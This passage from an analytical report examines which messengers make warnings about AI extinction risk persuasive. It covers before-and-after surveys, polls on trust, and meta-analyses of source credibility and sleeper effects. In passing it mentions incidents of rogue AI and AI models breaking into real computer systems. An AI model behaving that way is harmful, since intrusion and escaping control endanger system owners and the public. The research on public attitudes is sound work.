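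Items from the same outlet could differ in effect as much as items from different outlets. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and their average estimate rose by 11 points after they read Yudkowsky's article in Time, the largest rise in the study. After another Time article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, it rose by only about 4 points, level with the Fox article for the smallest rise. After the Fox video it rose by about 8 points, much the same as after the item from The Economist.

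The group also noted that the CNBC, CNN and Time items featured well-known people or university professors, and thought this might have helped. But Yampolskiy is a professor of computer science, and the article he co-wrote had one of the weakest effects on estimated risk. Both Time articles raised average concern by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the texts differed and so few people read them, these results don't show whether Yudkowsky is a better messenger than a professor. The surveys therefore seem a poor basis for a campaigner's choice of outlet or author.

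These results are also more than three years old, and public awareness of AI as an extinction risk has grown since. In 2023, only about 12% of participants listed AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any material. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives later figures for the same question: 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. If the last two surveys each had 300 participants, the margin of error on the 10-point rise between them is about 7 points.

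The group cautions that its method is rough, that some participants do not take every question seriously, and that 34% is not very meaningful by itself. It considers the upward trend more reliable and suggests that faster AI progress, a summer of incidents with rogue AI, and the resulting media attention may have caused it. These figures do not show whether any particular speaker contributed. In a test today, fewer people could add AI to their list after reading an article, because a third already list it, and those still unaware after so much coverage may be harder to reach.

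The before-and-after surveys at Harvard in March 2026 tested a live speaker, Nate Soares. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues and from people working on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

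The median estimate of the risk rose by 20 points, but the average rose by only about 6, from 50.5% to 56.9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* explains that participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

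About 180 people attended, so those figures leave out half the audience. Forty people completed the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was about 4 points. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave or lose interest, the rise could be even smaller. Some who stayed may also have felt pressure to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous.

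The result for experts is also weaker than it looks from the percentages, because only ten people described themselves as experts. Two of them (20%) lowered their estimates. Nine of the fifteen people who said they had heard a little about the subject before raised their estimates.

The audience also heard both Soares, an author who campaigns against superhuman AI, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist who tested his arguments, and both may have affected how believable the case seemed. Kestin's objections could have made Soares more credible by giving him something to answer, or weakened the effect of his talk.

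### Sponsors and unpublished results

Most of the people who ran these tests wanted the public to worry more about AI or to support regulating it. Those aims affected which messages they wrote, which comparisons they made and what they published, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

Engagious doesn't say who paid for its dial tests, and it published neither the scripts nor the scores. It also tested a "techno-optimistic" script against the pro-safety one and concluded that the optimistic arguments were weak, because participants did not believe many of the claims about health, food and the economy. An AI company might have chosen better arguments and speakers. Without the scripts, readers can't judge whether the comparison was fair.

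The MaxDiff survey came from people at three organisations: the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They name no outside funder in their acknowledgements. Trippenbach and colleagues already believed that extinction was a poor theme for mobilising people, and they present the survey as validating that view. They also wrote the three extinction messages that came last. But they take extinction risk seriously and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had some reason to hope those messages would do better.

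Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk at Harvard and co-wrote the study of the talk's effect. But he and Kestin published the exact questions, the number of people who dropped out and the unfavourable result among experts. The Existential Risk Observatory also published a poor result it could have left out, which was that a Time article by its own director, Barten, did little to raise estimates of the risk.

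Sponsors also choose how to word their questions, which can change the results. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger oversight of AI, asked voters about banning local data centers. When the alternative was to allow the centers with no rules for AI, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow them with safety and other rules, 38% did, though the ban was worded the same way. A sponsor could have published only the answer that suited its position, but the institute reported both and released the full wording and results.

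Selective publication is especially likely to mislead when a campaign tests several messengers. Suppose it tries five spokespeople on 100 people each, and all five are equally persuasive. Their results will still differ by chance, and the gap between the highest and lowest will average about 0.23 standard deviations. If the campaign publishes only that comparison, it will seem to have found a messenger effect large enough to base plans on. A reader who saw all five results and their sample sizes could work out that chance might explain the gap.

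Campaigns also have good reasons to keep results private, since opponents can read them too. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, has combined experiments on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos from January 2025 to March 2026. It published a chart showing that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The published slides include one example transcript, with a promise of guaranteed jobs, healthcare and housing for workers who lose their jobs to AI, but they don't compare speakers. With so many videos, the firm may already have enough material to compare kinds of speaker, at least on economic issues. But the scripts differ, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message, and an increase in support for Democrats is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe.

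### Plans to test messengers

The closest thing to a published result about insiders comes from a policy question in the June survey, in which AI Policy Institute found that 70% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported whistleblower protections for AI company employees. This is weak evidence that a former employee would persuade them, because people can want employees to be free to speak without believing everything they say. It does suggest that neither party's voters are generally hostile to insiders speaking out.

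In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications professional who had worked on climate change looked for an AI safety equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies what moves different parts of the public and whom they trust, then trains suitable people to speak to them. The writer found no organisation doing all of this for AI safety. The closest match was the Seismic Foundation's work on messages. The writer was especially interested in clinicians, scientists and religious leaders who could reach sceptical adults, and did not list former AI employees among them.

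That proposal grew into Common Signals, which is raising money for a pilot study in the United States. It plans to group Americans by their values and test which messages and trusted messengers change their understanding of AI and its risks. Social Change Lab, which studies protest and social movements, is also seeking funds for an experiment, which it describes in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Social Change Lab names its recent funders, including the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, and says it raised about $240,000 in a year for its work on AI, climate and animals. Neither group has published results yet. To test a former AI company employee as a messenger, the Common Signals pilot would need little more than another version of the text and enough people to read it.

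## Whom do people say they trust on AI, and do their answers predict persuasion?

Until somebody runs such a test, campaigners choosing a spokesperson can rely only on polls about trust. Americans consistently say they trust independent experts more than AI companies. But no published poll appears to have asked about former employees of those companies or people who campaign on AI.

The largest poll is the Public Record survey by Anthropic (2026), an AI company and Coxon's former employer. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for it between November 1 and December 11, 2025, and Anthropic published the first results in June 2026. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. By comparison, 19% trusted state and local government, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies,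 and 43% independent experts. Anthropic gives no party breakdown for this question. People who use AI every day both at work and at home, about 6% of Americans, were more trusting of every institution, including AI companies.

A former employee doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Respondents might see one as an independent expert or as part of the AI industry, and those two answers are 28 points apart.

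### How the question changes the answer

Other polls have produced quite different figures for AI companies and their leaders. For *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin 2026), the polling firm Morning Consult showed people lists of statements about American AI companies. Of those polled, 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run them. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that the other 88% of Americans distrust AI executives.

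A poll by CNBC and Generation Lab asked young adults whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. The sample was 1,088, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026). TechSpot reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman came second. At least 65% distrusted each of the nine. Nadella's 35% and the 65% add up to 100%, so the poll seems to have had no "don't know" option, and people would have had to say whether they trusted leaders they had never heard of.

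Poll questions about companies vary, as do those about their leaders. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. When the AI Policy Institute had voters choose between government-led and company-led safety standards, 24% chose the companies. Majorities of both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (61%) chose government.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Favourable to companies or leaders |
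| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% |
| Laughlin | 1,048 US adults, May 6, 2026 | Whether AI companies' leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy" | 12% |
| TechSpot | 1,088 people aged 18 to 34, published August 2026 | Trust in nine named leaders to act responsibly on AI | At most 35% |
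| Semafor | US adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11, 2026 | Company-led or government-led safety standards | 24% |

Even the ranking of institutions can depend on the question. AI companies ranked below the federal government in Anthropic's survey, but well above it when Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. In the Morning Consult poll, net trust (the share who said yes minus the share who said no) was −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government. Using AI responsibly is a more modest task than deciding how everyone else will live with it, and people may judge the two by different standards.

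### Trust to decide and trust to warn

Neither question is about warnings. People who let a company decide how to build AI have to rely on its aims and judgement for years, but to believe a warning, they need only think the speaker would have been less likely to give it if the danger weren't real.

An example with invented numbers shows how a messenger whom people would never put in charge could still change their minds more than one they admire. A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is serious. They expect an executive to warn about it 30% of the time if it is serious and 10% of the time if it isn't. The executive's warning is three times as likely if the danger is serious, so it raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a 43% chance. The listener likes and trusts an activist, but expects the activist to warn 90% of the time if the danger is serious and 75% of the time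 if it isn't, so the activist's warning raises their estimate only from 20% to about 23%.

The result depends on what the listener thinks of the executive's motives. A listener who believes that executives talk up danger to make their products look powerful, and would do so just as often if there were none, should not change their estimate after hearing the warning. In Morning Consult's survey, 33% agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, and 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks. People who expect companies to hide problems have some reason to take an admission seriously. An admission can also hurt the companies, because doomsday talk may encourage voters to push for regulation, as Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) pointed out.

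Polls from autumn 2026 fit the idea that people can distrust executives and still believe their warnings. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reported that most American voters doubt that the people running AI companies will put society first in their decisions. A month earlier, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted those leaders' warnings that AI could destroy humanity. But people may not have got this fear from executives, since by then they had also heard about Coxon and about AI models breaking into real computer systems.

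The survey question closest to measuring trust in a warning comes from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The institute asked respondents who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, and separately whom they most trusted for guidance on AI safety. For decisions, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies developing AI in fourth place. For guidance, people favoured university and non-profit AI researchers, international bodies, and independent technology journalists. The two questions differ because people can rely on a journalist to tell them about a danger without wanting journalists to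 decide what to build.

The Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports a figure of 69% for trust in guidance from university researchers, non-profit researchers and international bodies. Because the figure combines all three groups, it doesn't show what share trust scientists, and it can't be compared with Anthropic's 43%.

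One in five people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 29% among conservatives and 31% among Republican women. It was 30% even among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, who ought to be the easiest for a campaign to recruit.

The survey also offered "AI company executives and engineers" as an answer. This is closer to an insider than any option in the other polls, but it groups executives with engineers and doesn't mention former employees. Among the 15% of people who knew least about what AI can already do, it was chosen as often as university researchers. Among everyone else, it was not one of the leading choices.

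### What people think of AI scientists

The public may trust a scientist who warns about AI less than it trusts scientists in general. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated 13 statements from 1 to 5, on topics such as competence, honesty, caution and benefits. National panels of 1,555 adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025 answered the questions about AI scientists and scientists in general, and 1,538 adults answered those about climate scientists in November 2023.

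AI scientists came out worst. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences, which is one part of their "prudence" measure. AI scientists scored 2.33 on this item in 2025, their lowest score on any statement, compared with 2.85 for scientists in general. But the gaps on shared values and personal benefit were about as large, and the gap on trustworthiness was slightly larger (2.97 against 3.56). The gap on competence was much smaller (3.65 against 3.91). People seem to doubt AI scientists' caution and motives more than their ability.

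Not all of these doubts count against a scientist who warns about AI. People who think AI research has unintended consequences already agree with part of the warning. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), 69.5% of the 2,519 U.S. adults surveyed in October 2025 expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences. The low score for trustworthiness is a bigger problem because it concerns the speaker rather than the technology.

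"AI scientist" is also an ambiguous label. Some people will have pictured a professor and others an engineer at OpenAI, and the label fits Coxon and Stuart Russell equally well. The Future of Life Institute's respondents put AI researchers first when the answer option specified that they worked at universities. A campaign with a university scientist as its spokesperson would probably benefit from mentioning the university.

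### Party differences

Liberals and conservatives differ less in how they rate AI scientists than in how they rate other scientists. On Walter and colleagues' five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the difference was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. The smaller gap is only partly good news for campaigners, because it comes from liberals marking AI scientists down more than conservatives do. In 2025, the drop from scientists in general to AI scientists was 0.57 points larger among liberals.

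Eom and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to see AI as very or extremely risky for society (48.7% and 47.0%), but they differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *Public perception of scientists* (2023) describes earlier research in which conservatives viewed scientific research positively but the scientific community negatively. If that applies to AI, a safety test result might persuade them more than a scientist's opinion.

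Trust in the companies has moved in the opposite direction. Morning Consult measures net trust in AI brands, which is the share of people who trust a brand to do the right thing minus the share who distrust it. Among Democrats, the average for ten brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that AI firms other than Anthropic had all shifted to the right.

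In the Engagious dial tests, conservatives were the ones who found the executives' warnings unconvincing, although Republicans should have been the easier audience if trust in companies carried over to warnings from their leaders. The groups were small and the two kinds of trust aren't identical, but a plausible explanation is that someone who trusts an AI company may expect it to deal with the danger, and feel reassured.

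The employer's name may not mean much to most people. In March and April 2026, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic or didn't know it, compared with 44% for OpenAI. At the time, the company name in "a former Anthropic researcher" would have told most people little about the speaker, though Coxon's resignation has probably changed that.

### When the less credible article raised more concern

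An experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford measured both credibility and persuasion. Johanna, who described the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles explaining that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

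The fearful article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% gave the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Yet readers found the fearful article less credible than the hopeful one, so their credibility ratings did not predict which article would raise concern the most.

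The articles ranked differently on other outcomes. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The fearful article raised support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people somewhat more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks.

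Johanna concludes that fear and message credibility are the keys to raising perceived risk. Random assignment supports only part of that conclusion. It shows how each article affected people's views, fear and credibility ratings. It doesn't show that credibility then changed their views, because the study randomized which article people read, not how credible they found it. Readers who were already worried about AI would tend both to believe the article and to rate the risk as high.

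In an invented example, the fearful article scores 0.4 points lower on credibility than the hopeful one, and each extra point of credibility goes with a risk rating 0.3 points higher. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that the fearful article's lower credibility lowered perceived risk by 0.12 points. If half of the link between credibility and perceived risk comes from what readers believed beforehand, the true reduction is only 0.06 points.

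Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out in a comment that the study used only one article for each tone, so something besides the emotion could explain the differences. Johanna also says that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. And the experiment didn't vary who gave the warning, so "credibility" here means the credibility of an article. A believable speaker might make a frightening article more credible without making it less frightening. That would be the best combination if both of Johanna's explanations are right, but the study didn't test it.

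### How far trust can rank the four messengers

In polls, people say they trust independent or university scientists much more than AI executives, whether they are asked about decisions or guidance. The polls don't show where the other two messengers, former employees and activists, rank. People might trust a former employee as an independent expert or distrust one as part of the industry, depending on the label. Researchers at non-profits did well in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and some of them campaign, but the result may not apply to people described as activists, because "researcher" is a more flattering word.

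Scientists lead in stated trust, but that may not make them more persuasive. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, people trusted scientists much more than news media, yet scientists had almost no advantage in changing beliefs. Polls also ask about scientists as a group, whom Americans know mostly from the news and films, according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018). The study mainly found that what scientists say about a controversial risk changes how credible they seem. A trusted scientist could lose some trust by predicting human extinction, and an unknown former employee could gain some by describing what happened at work.

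## How large are messenger effects, and do they last?

When people already have an opinion on a subject, a source they find credible typically moves their answers 0.24 to 0.33 standard deviations further than one they don't. About two weeks later, at least a third of that advantage is gone. These figures come from experiments on subjects other than AI, mostly decades old and mostly with students. Campaigners can use them as a rough benchmark for claims that a former AI company employee persuades better than somebody else, but not as a forecast.

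### Credible and less credible sources

*Source effects in communication and persuasion research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993) combined the results of earlier experiments that changed a message's source. On average, the source explained 9% of the variance in how far people were persuaded. The average was higher, 16%, in experiments that compared an expert with a non-expert. These percentages convert to large effect sizes. The correlation r is the square root of the explained variance, so 9% means r = 0.3. With two equal groups, the effect size d = 2r / √(1 − r²), which is about 0.63 for 9% and about 0.87 for 16%.

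Both figures are probably too high, because Wilson and Sherrell averaged only studies with statistically significant results, which left out experiments in which the source made little difference. The figure for expertise also applies to only some of the choices campaigners face. It is relevant to choosing between an AI expert and an activist without that expertise, but not to choosing between a university computer scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, who are both experts on AI.

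*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and concluded that credible sources generally persuade more than less credible ones, but that credibility can be a liability under some conditions.

A later meta-analysis, *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), combined 53 datasets from about 4,500 people in total. Each experiment attributed a message to a credible source for some participants and a non-credible one for others, then measured opinions at least twice. The credible source had an average advantage of d = 0.42 straight after the message and 0.23 about two weeks later. The advantage was largest when people had no prior opinion on the topic and knew little about it.

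| Audience | Credible source's advantage at once (d) | About two weeks later (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No earlier opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Earlier opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Earlier opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Kumkale and colleagues mostly used the topic to infer what participants thought and knew, so the categories are approximate. Most American adults now have some opinion about the dangers of AI, so the last two rows are the better guide to a general warning. The source might matter more for an issue people have never considered, such as a particular bill on testing AI models.

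Even 0.33 is a high estimate of the gap between a scientist and a former employee. Kumkale and colleagues included only experiments in which participants found one source more credible, and some of the contrasts were extreme. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), some students read an article on atomic submarines attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the development of the atomic bomb, while others read the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Before the experiment, 94% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy. A campaign that reports that a former employee beat a scientist by 0.3 is claiming roughly the advantage that a trusted source has over a distrusted one.

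A comparison with anonymous messages also suggests that the gap may be small. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than similar messages with no source. They suggest that people assume a source is credible unless they learn otherwise. In that case, a scientist and a former employee should be about equally persuasive to an audience that has no reason to doubt either. The larger difference would be between them and a messenger whose motives the audience suspects.

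### An AI author and a biased chatbot

Two recent experiments that seem to disagree about source labels are both consistent with this. In the first, Gallegos and colleagues credited policy messages to an AI model, a human expert or nobody. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, but the 95% interval runs from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The AI label and no label produced almost identical results. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the small difference.

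The second study, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), involved 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change the belief over three exchanges. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added facts about Sam Altman's donations and statements, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the party the participant opposed.

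Agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest warning. That warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), and it lowered the share of people who gave up the belief altogether from 34% to 22%.

The most convincing explanation for the different results is that only the second experiment gave people a reason to think the source was against them. Both of Gallegos and colleagues' labels described an expert. DiGiuseppe and Robison also showed one group a general notice about bias in AI systems that didn't mention a party, and it made no measurable difference. That group used the same chatbot and discussed the same topics, so the damage seems to come from suspecting that the source is on the opposing side rather than from thinking it might be wrong.

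The difference in format may have contributed. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, while participants in the first experiment had a fixed text and couldn't argue back. The strength of prior opinions is a less likely explanation. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and Kumkale and colleagues' results suggest that this should have made the source matter more.

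The results may also be closer than they look. Gallegos and colleagues' best estimate is a reduction of about a tenth in the messages' average effect, but their interval includes reductions of up to 2.89 points, or about 30%. Their experiment therefore doesn't rule out a reduction as large as 28%.

A campaign may have more to lose than to gain from its choice of messenger. Describing the speaker as a former employee might add little if people would have believed the warning anyway, while an opponent who ties the speaker to a disliked party could reduce the warning's effect by a quarter. This assumes people would respond to a human speaker as they did to ChatGPT, which neither experiment tested.

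### How far a message moves people at all

A better messenger can add little to a message that hardly changes anyone's mind. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a 2024 survey of about 570 Americans, which the research group AI Impacts ran in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similar, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

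In the main round of 500 people, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points from a starting average of 24%. About 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. If a messenger made the arguments 28% more persuasive, the average would rise by another 0.4 points, which only a very large experiment could detect.

AI Impacts describes the survey as small and scrappy, and some of its results are hard to interpret. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People also changed their estimates much more often when they answered with a slider than with buttons or a text box.

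Counterarguments made a bigger difference than most of the arguments did. In the first round, each argument appeared with objections underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose overall. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the rounds, but the reversal suggests that tests in which the speaker faces no opposition may overstate the effect of, for example, a former employee who appears on television beside someone who disagrees.

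Longer appeals may also have larger effects than short written arguments. Risk estimates rose more after the talk and structured conversation at Harvard studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, though that audience had chosen to attend.

Political advertising offers much more evidence on how messages differ. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 randomized experiments that American campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Hewitt and colleagues had the platform's complete archive, so selective publication could not distort their results. They found "small but meaningful variation" between advertisements.

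An invented example shows how much a campaign can gain from small differences between advertisements. Suppose the average advertisement raises support by 2 points, and the advertisements' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of five would then raise support by about 3.2 points on average. But the campaign has to find the best one by testing. If the tests' random errors also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the advertisement it picks will have a true effect of about 2.8 points on average. Its test result will average about 3.6 points, because random error usually raises the top score.

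Hewitt and colleagues also found that common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in predicting which advertisements worked, and that how well they predicted this depended on the context. The idea that insiders make the best messengers could have the same problem. For example, a former employee might persuade more people than a scientist in the month after a safety incident, but fewer a year later.

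### What remains after a few weeks

The submarine article was one of four in Hovland and Weiss's experiment with students at Yale. Each article ended with the name of a trusted or distrusted source, and the main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved towards an article's position and subtracted how often they moved away. Immediately after reading, this net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later it was about 12% and 14%, so the trusted sources no longer had an advantage.

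The students had learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering 82% and 84% of factual questions correctly. Hovland and Weiss concluded that students had understood the distrusted articles but resisted accepting them, and that this resistance faded faster than their memory of the content. Many could still name the source after four weeks, but they may have stopped thinking of it when the subject came up.

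A delayed rise in persuasion of this kind is called the sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis covered 72 sets of data, with an average gap of 18 days before the first follow-up. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by d = 0.21. Agreement with messages that people had reason to discount, usually because the source lacked credibility, rose by 0.08. But people who had read no message changed by the same 0.08, so on average the discounted messages did not become more persuasive over time. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed mainly because the trusted sources' messages became less persuasive.

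Under some conditions, a message that people initially discount can become noticeably more persuasive over time. Kumkale and Albarracín found larger increases in persuasion when the arguments were strong, when the reason for doubt had at first cancelled most of the message's effect, when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt after the message. Suppose a former employee gives a detailed warning, and a critic then reveals that the speaker owns shares in a competitor. The criticism could reduce the warning's effect for a few weeks, and some of the effect could then return as people stop connecting the criticism with the warning.

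Reminding people of the source can preserve its influence. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, which Kumkale and colleagues included in their data, a credible speaker started with an advantage of 0.35. Three weeks later, the advantage was 0.75 among people the experimenters reminded of the speaker and 0.02 among the others. The groups had only about 40 to 50 people for each speaker, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. News coverage could similarly remind people of someone like Coxon. Hovland and Weiss also warned that the sleeper effect might not occur when people associate a speaker so closely with a position that the subject itself reminds them of the speaker.

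The effect of a message's content tends to last longer than the effect of its source. In the experiments that included a message with no named source, agreement fell by only 0.07 between the first and second measurements. A former employee who describes a failed safety test gives the audience something to remember after they have forgotten who said it. If this pattern holds for AI, inside knowledge should have a longer-lasting effect than the description "former employee", although nobody has tested the two separately.

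### From credibility to action

A campaign can measure whether people believe the speaker, come to see AI as more dangerous, support a policy, or take action. Messengers often differ most in whether people believe them. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the share of students who called a source trustworthy differed by an average of 78 percentage points between the trusted and distrusted sources, while the immediate net change in opinion differed by 16 points. Brodeur and colleagues' comparison of scientists and news media found the same pattern.

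DiGiuseppe and Robison found a milder version of the same pattern. The strongest warning lowered people's ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness by d = 0.31 and reduced the change in their economic beliefs by a smaller 0.22 standard deviations. Trust in AI chatbots in general, which is less directly tied to the conversation, fell by only 0.10.

Messenger effects tend to shrink at each step from credibility to belief, policy support and action, because each step also depends on other things. In an invented example, a label raises a speaker's credibility by 0.5 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of credibility raises belief in the risk by 0.4 standard deviations, each of belief raises policy support by 0.4, and each of policy support raises willingness to act by 0.3. The label then raises belief by 0.2 standard deviations, policy support by 0.08 and willingness to act by 0.024.

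People don't always go through these steps in order. Conservatives in the Engagious dial tests supported AI safety policies without accepting the executives' warnings, so a messenger could change support for a policy without changing belief in catastrophe. A campaign that wants a law passed should therefore ask people whether they support it rather than infer support from their fear of AI. Willingness to act is also only a proxy for action. Gallegos and colleagues asked whether people intended to share the message and found no significant difference between labels, but they didn't record whether anyone shared it.

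An effect of 0.024 on action is tiny for an individual. If 5% of readers would have signed a petition anyway, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 5.25%, or one extra signature per 400 readers. A million readers of the warning would still add about 2,500 signatures.

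## Does it help when a speaker turns against a former side?

In theory, a warning should be more persuasive when it comes from a former employee of the organization being criticized, because listeners consider why somebody takes a position as well as whether it is right. Experiments give this idea some support. Speakers who argue against their apparent interest or their own party often do a little better than speakers who say what people expect, but several of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. In the most detailed test of a speaker who had changed sides, hearing about the change made people rate his arguments as stronger but did not clearly make him more credible.

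### Why an unexpected position can be convincing

Attribution theory describes how people explain each other's behaviour. Suppose a factory's lawyer says that its waste is harmless. Listeners can explain the statement by the lawyer's job, so they learn little about the waste. If the same lawyer says that the waste is poisoning a river, the job was a reason to say the opposite, so strong evidence is the most likely remaining explanation. The psychologist Harold Kelley called the first kind of reasoning discounting and the second augmentation.

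Eagly, Wood and Chaiken applied them to persuasion in a 1978 experiment, which *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes in detail. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main industry had to change how it disposed of waste. A rapid change would put the company's finances at risk, but a gradual one might permanently pollute the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer's past and the audience for the speech.

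If the lawyer had previously been affiliated with environmental interests, participants suspected a "knowledge bias", meaning that he was sincere but had a distorted picture of the facts. If he was speaking to environmentalists and to business owners who depended on tourism, they suspected a "reporting bias", meaning that he was telling the audience what it wanted to hear, and they thought he was insincere as well as unreliable. In both cases he persuaded people less than a lawyer whose past or audience gave him reason to take the opposite position.

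A lawyer arguing the environmental side was therefore more persuasive with a background in industry than with an environmental one. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a former insider with an activist. But the participants started with neutral opinions about a town they had never heard of, and a lawyer who once worked with industry is a less dramatic figure than someone who has just resigned in protest.

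*Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) summarises more recent research, which also finds that people distinguish a biased source from an untrustworthy one. The distinction is useful for comparing messengers of AI risk, since listeners may think that an activist is sincere but one-sided and that an executive is well informed but guarded. Resigning gives a researcher more freedom to speak, but it doesn't remove knowledge bias, because a listener may still believe that years among colleagues who expect superintelligence have distorted the researcher's judgement. Resigning can also create a new reporting bias if the listener suspects a grudge or a planned career in commentary.

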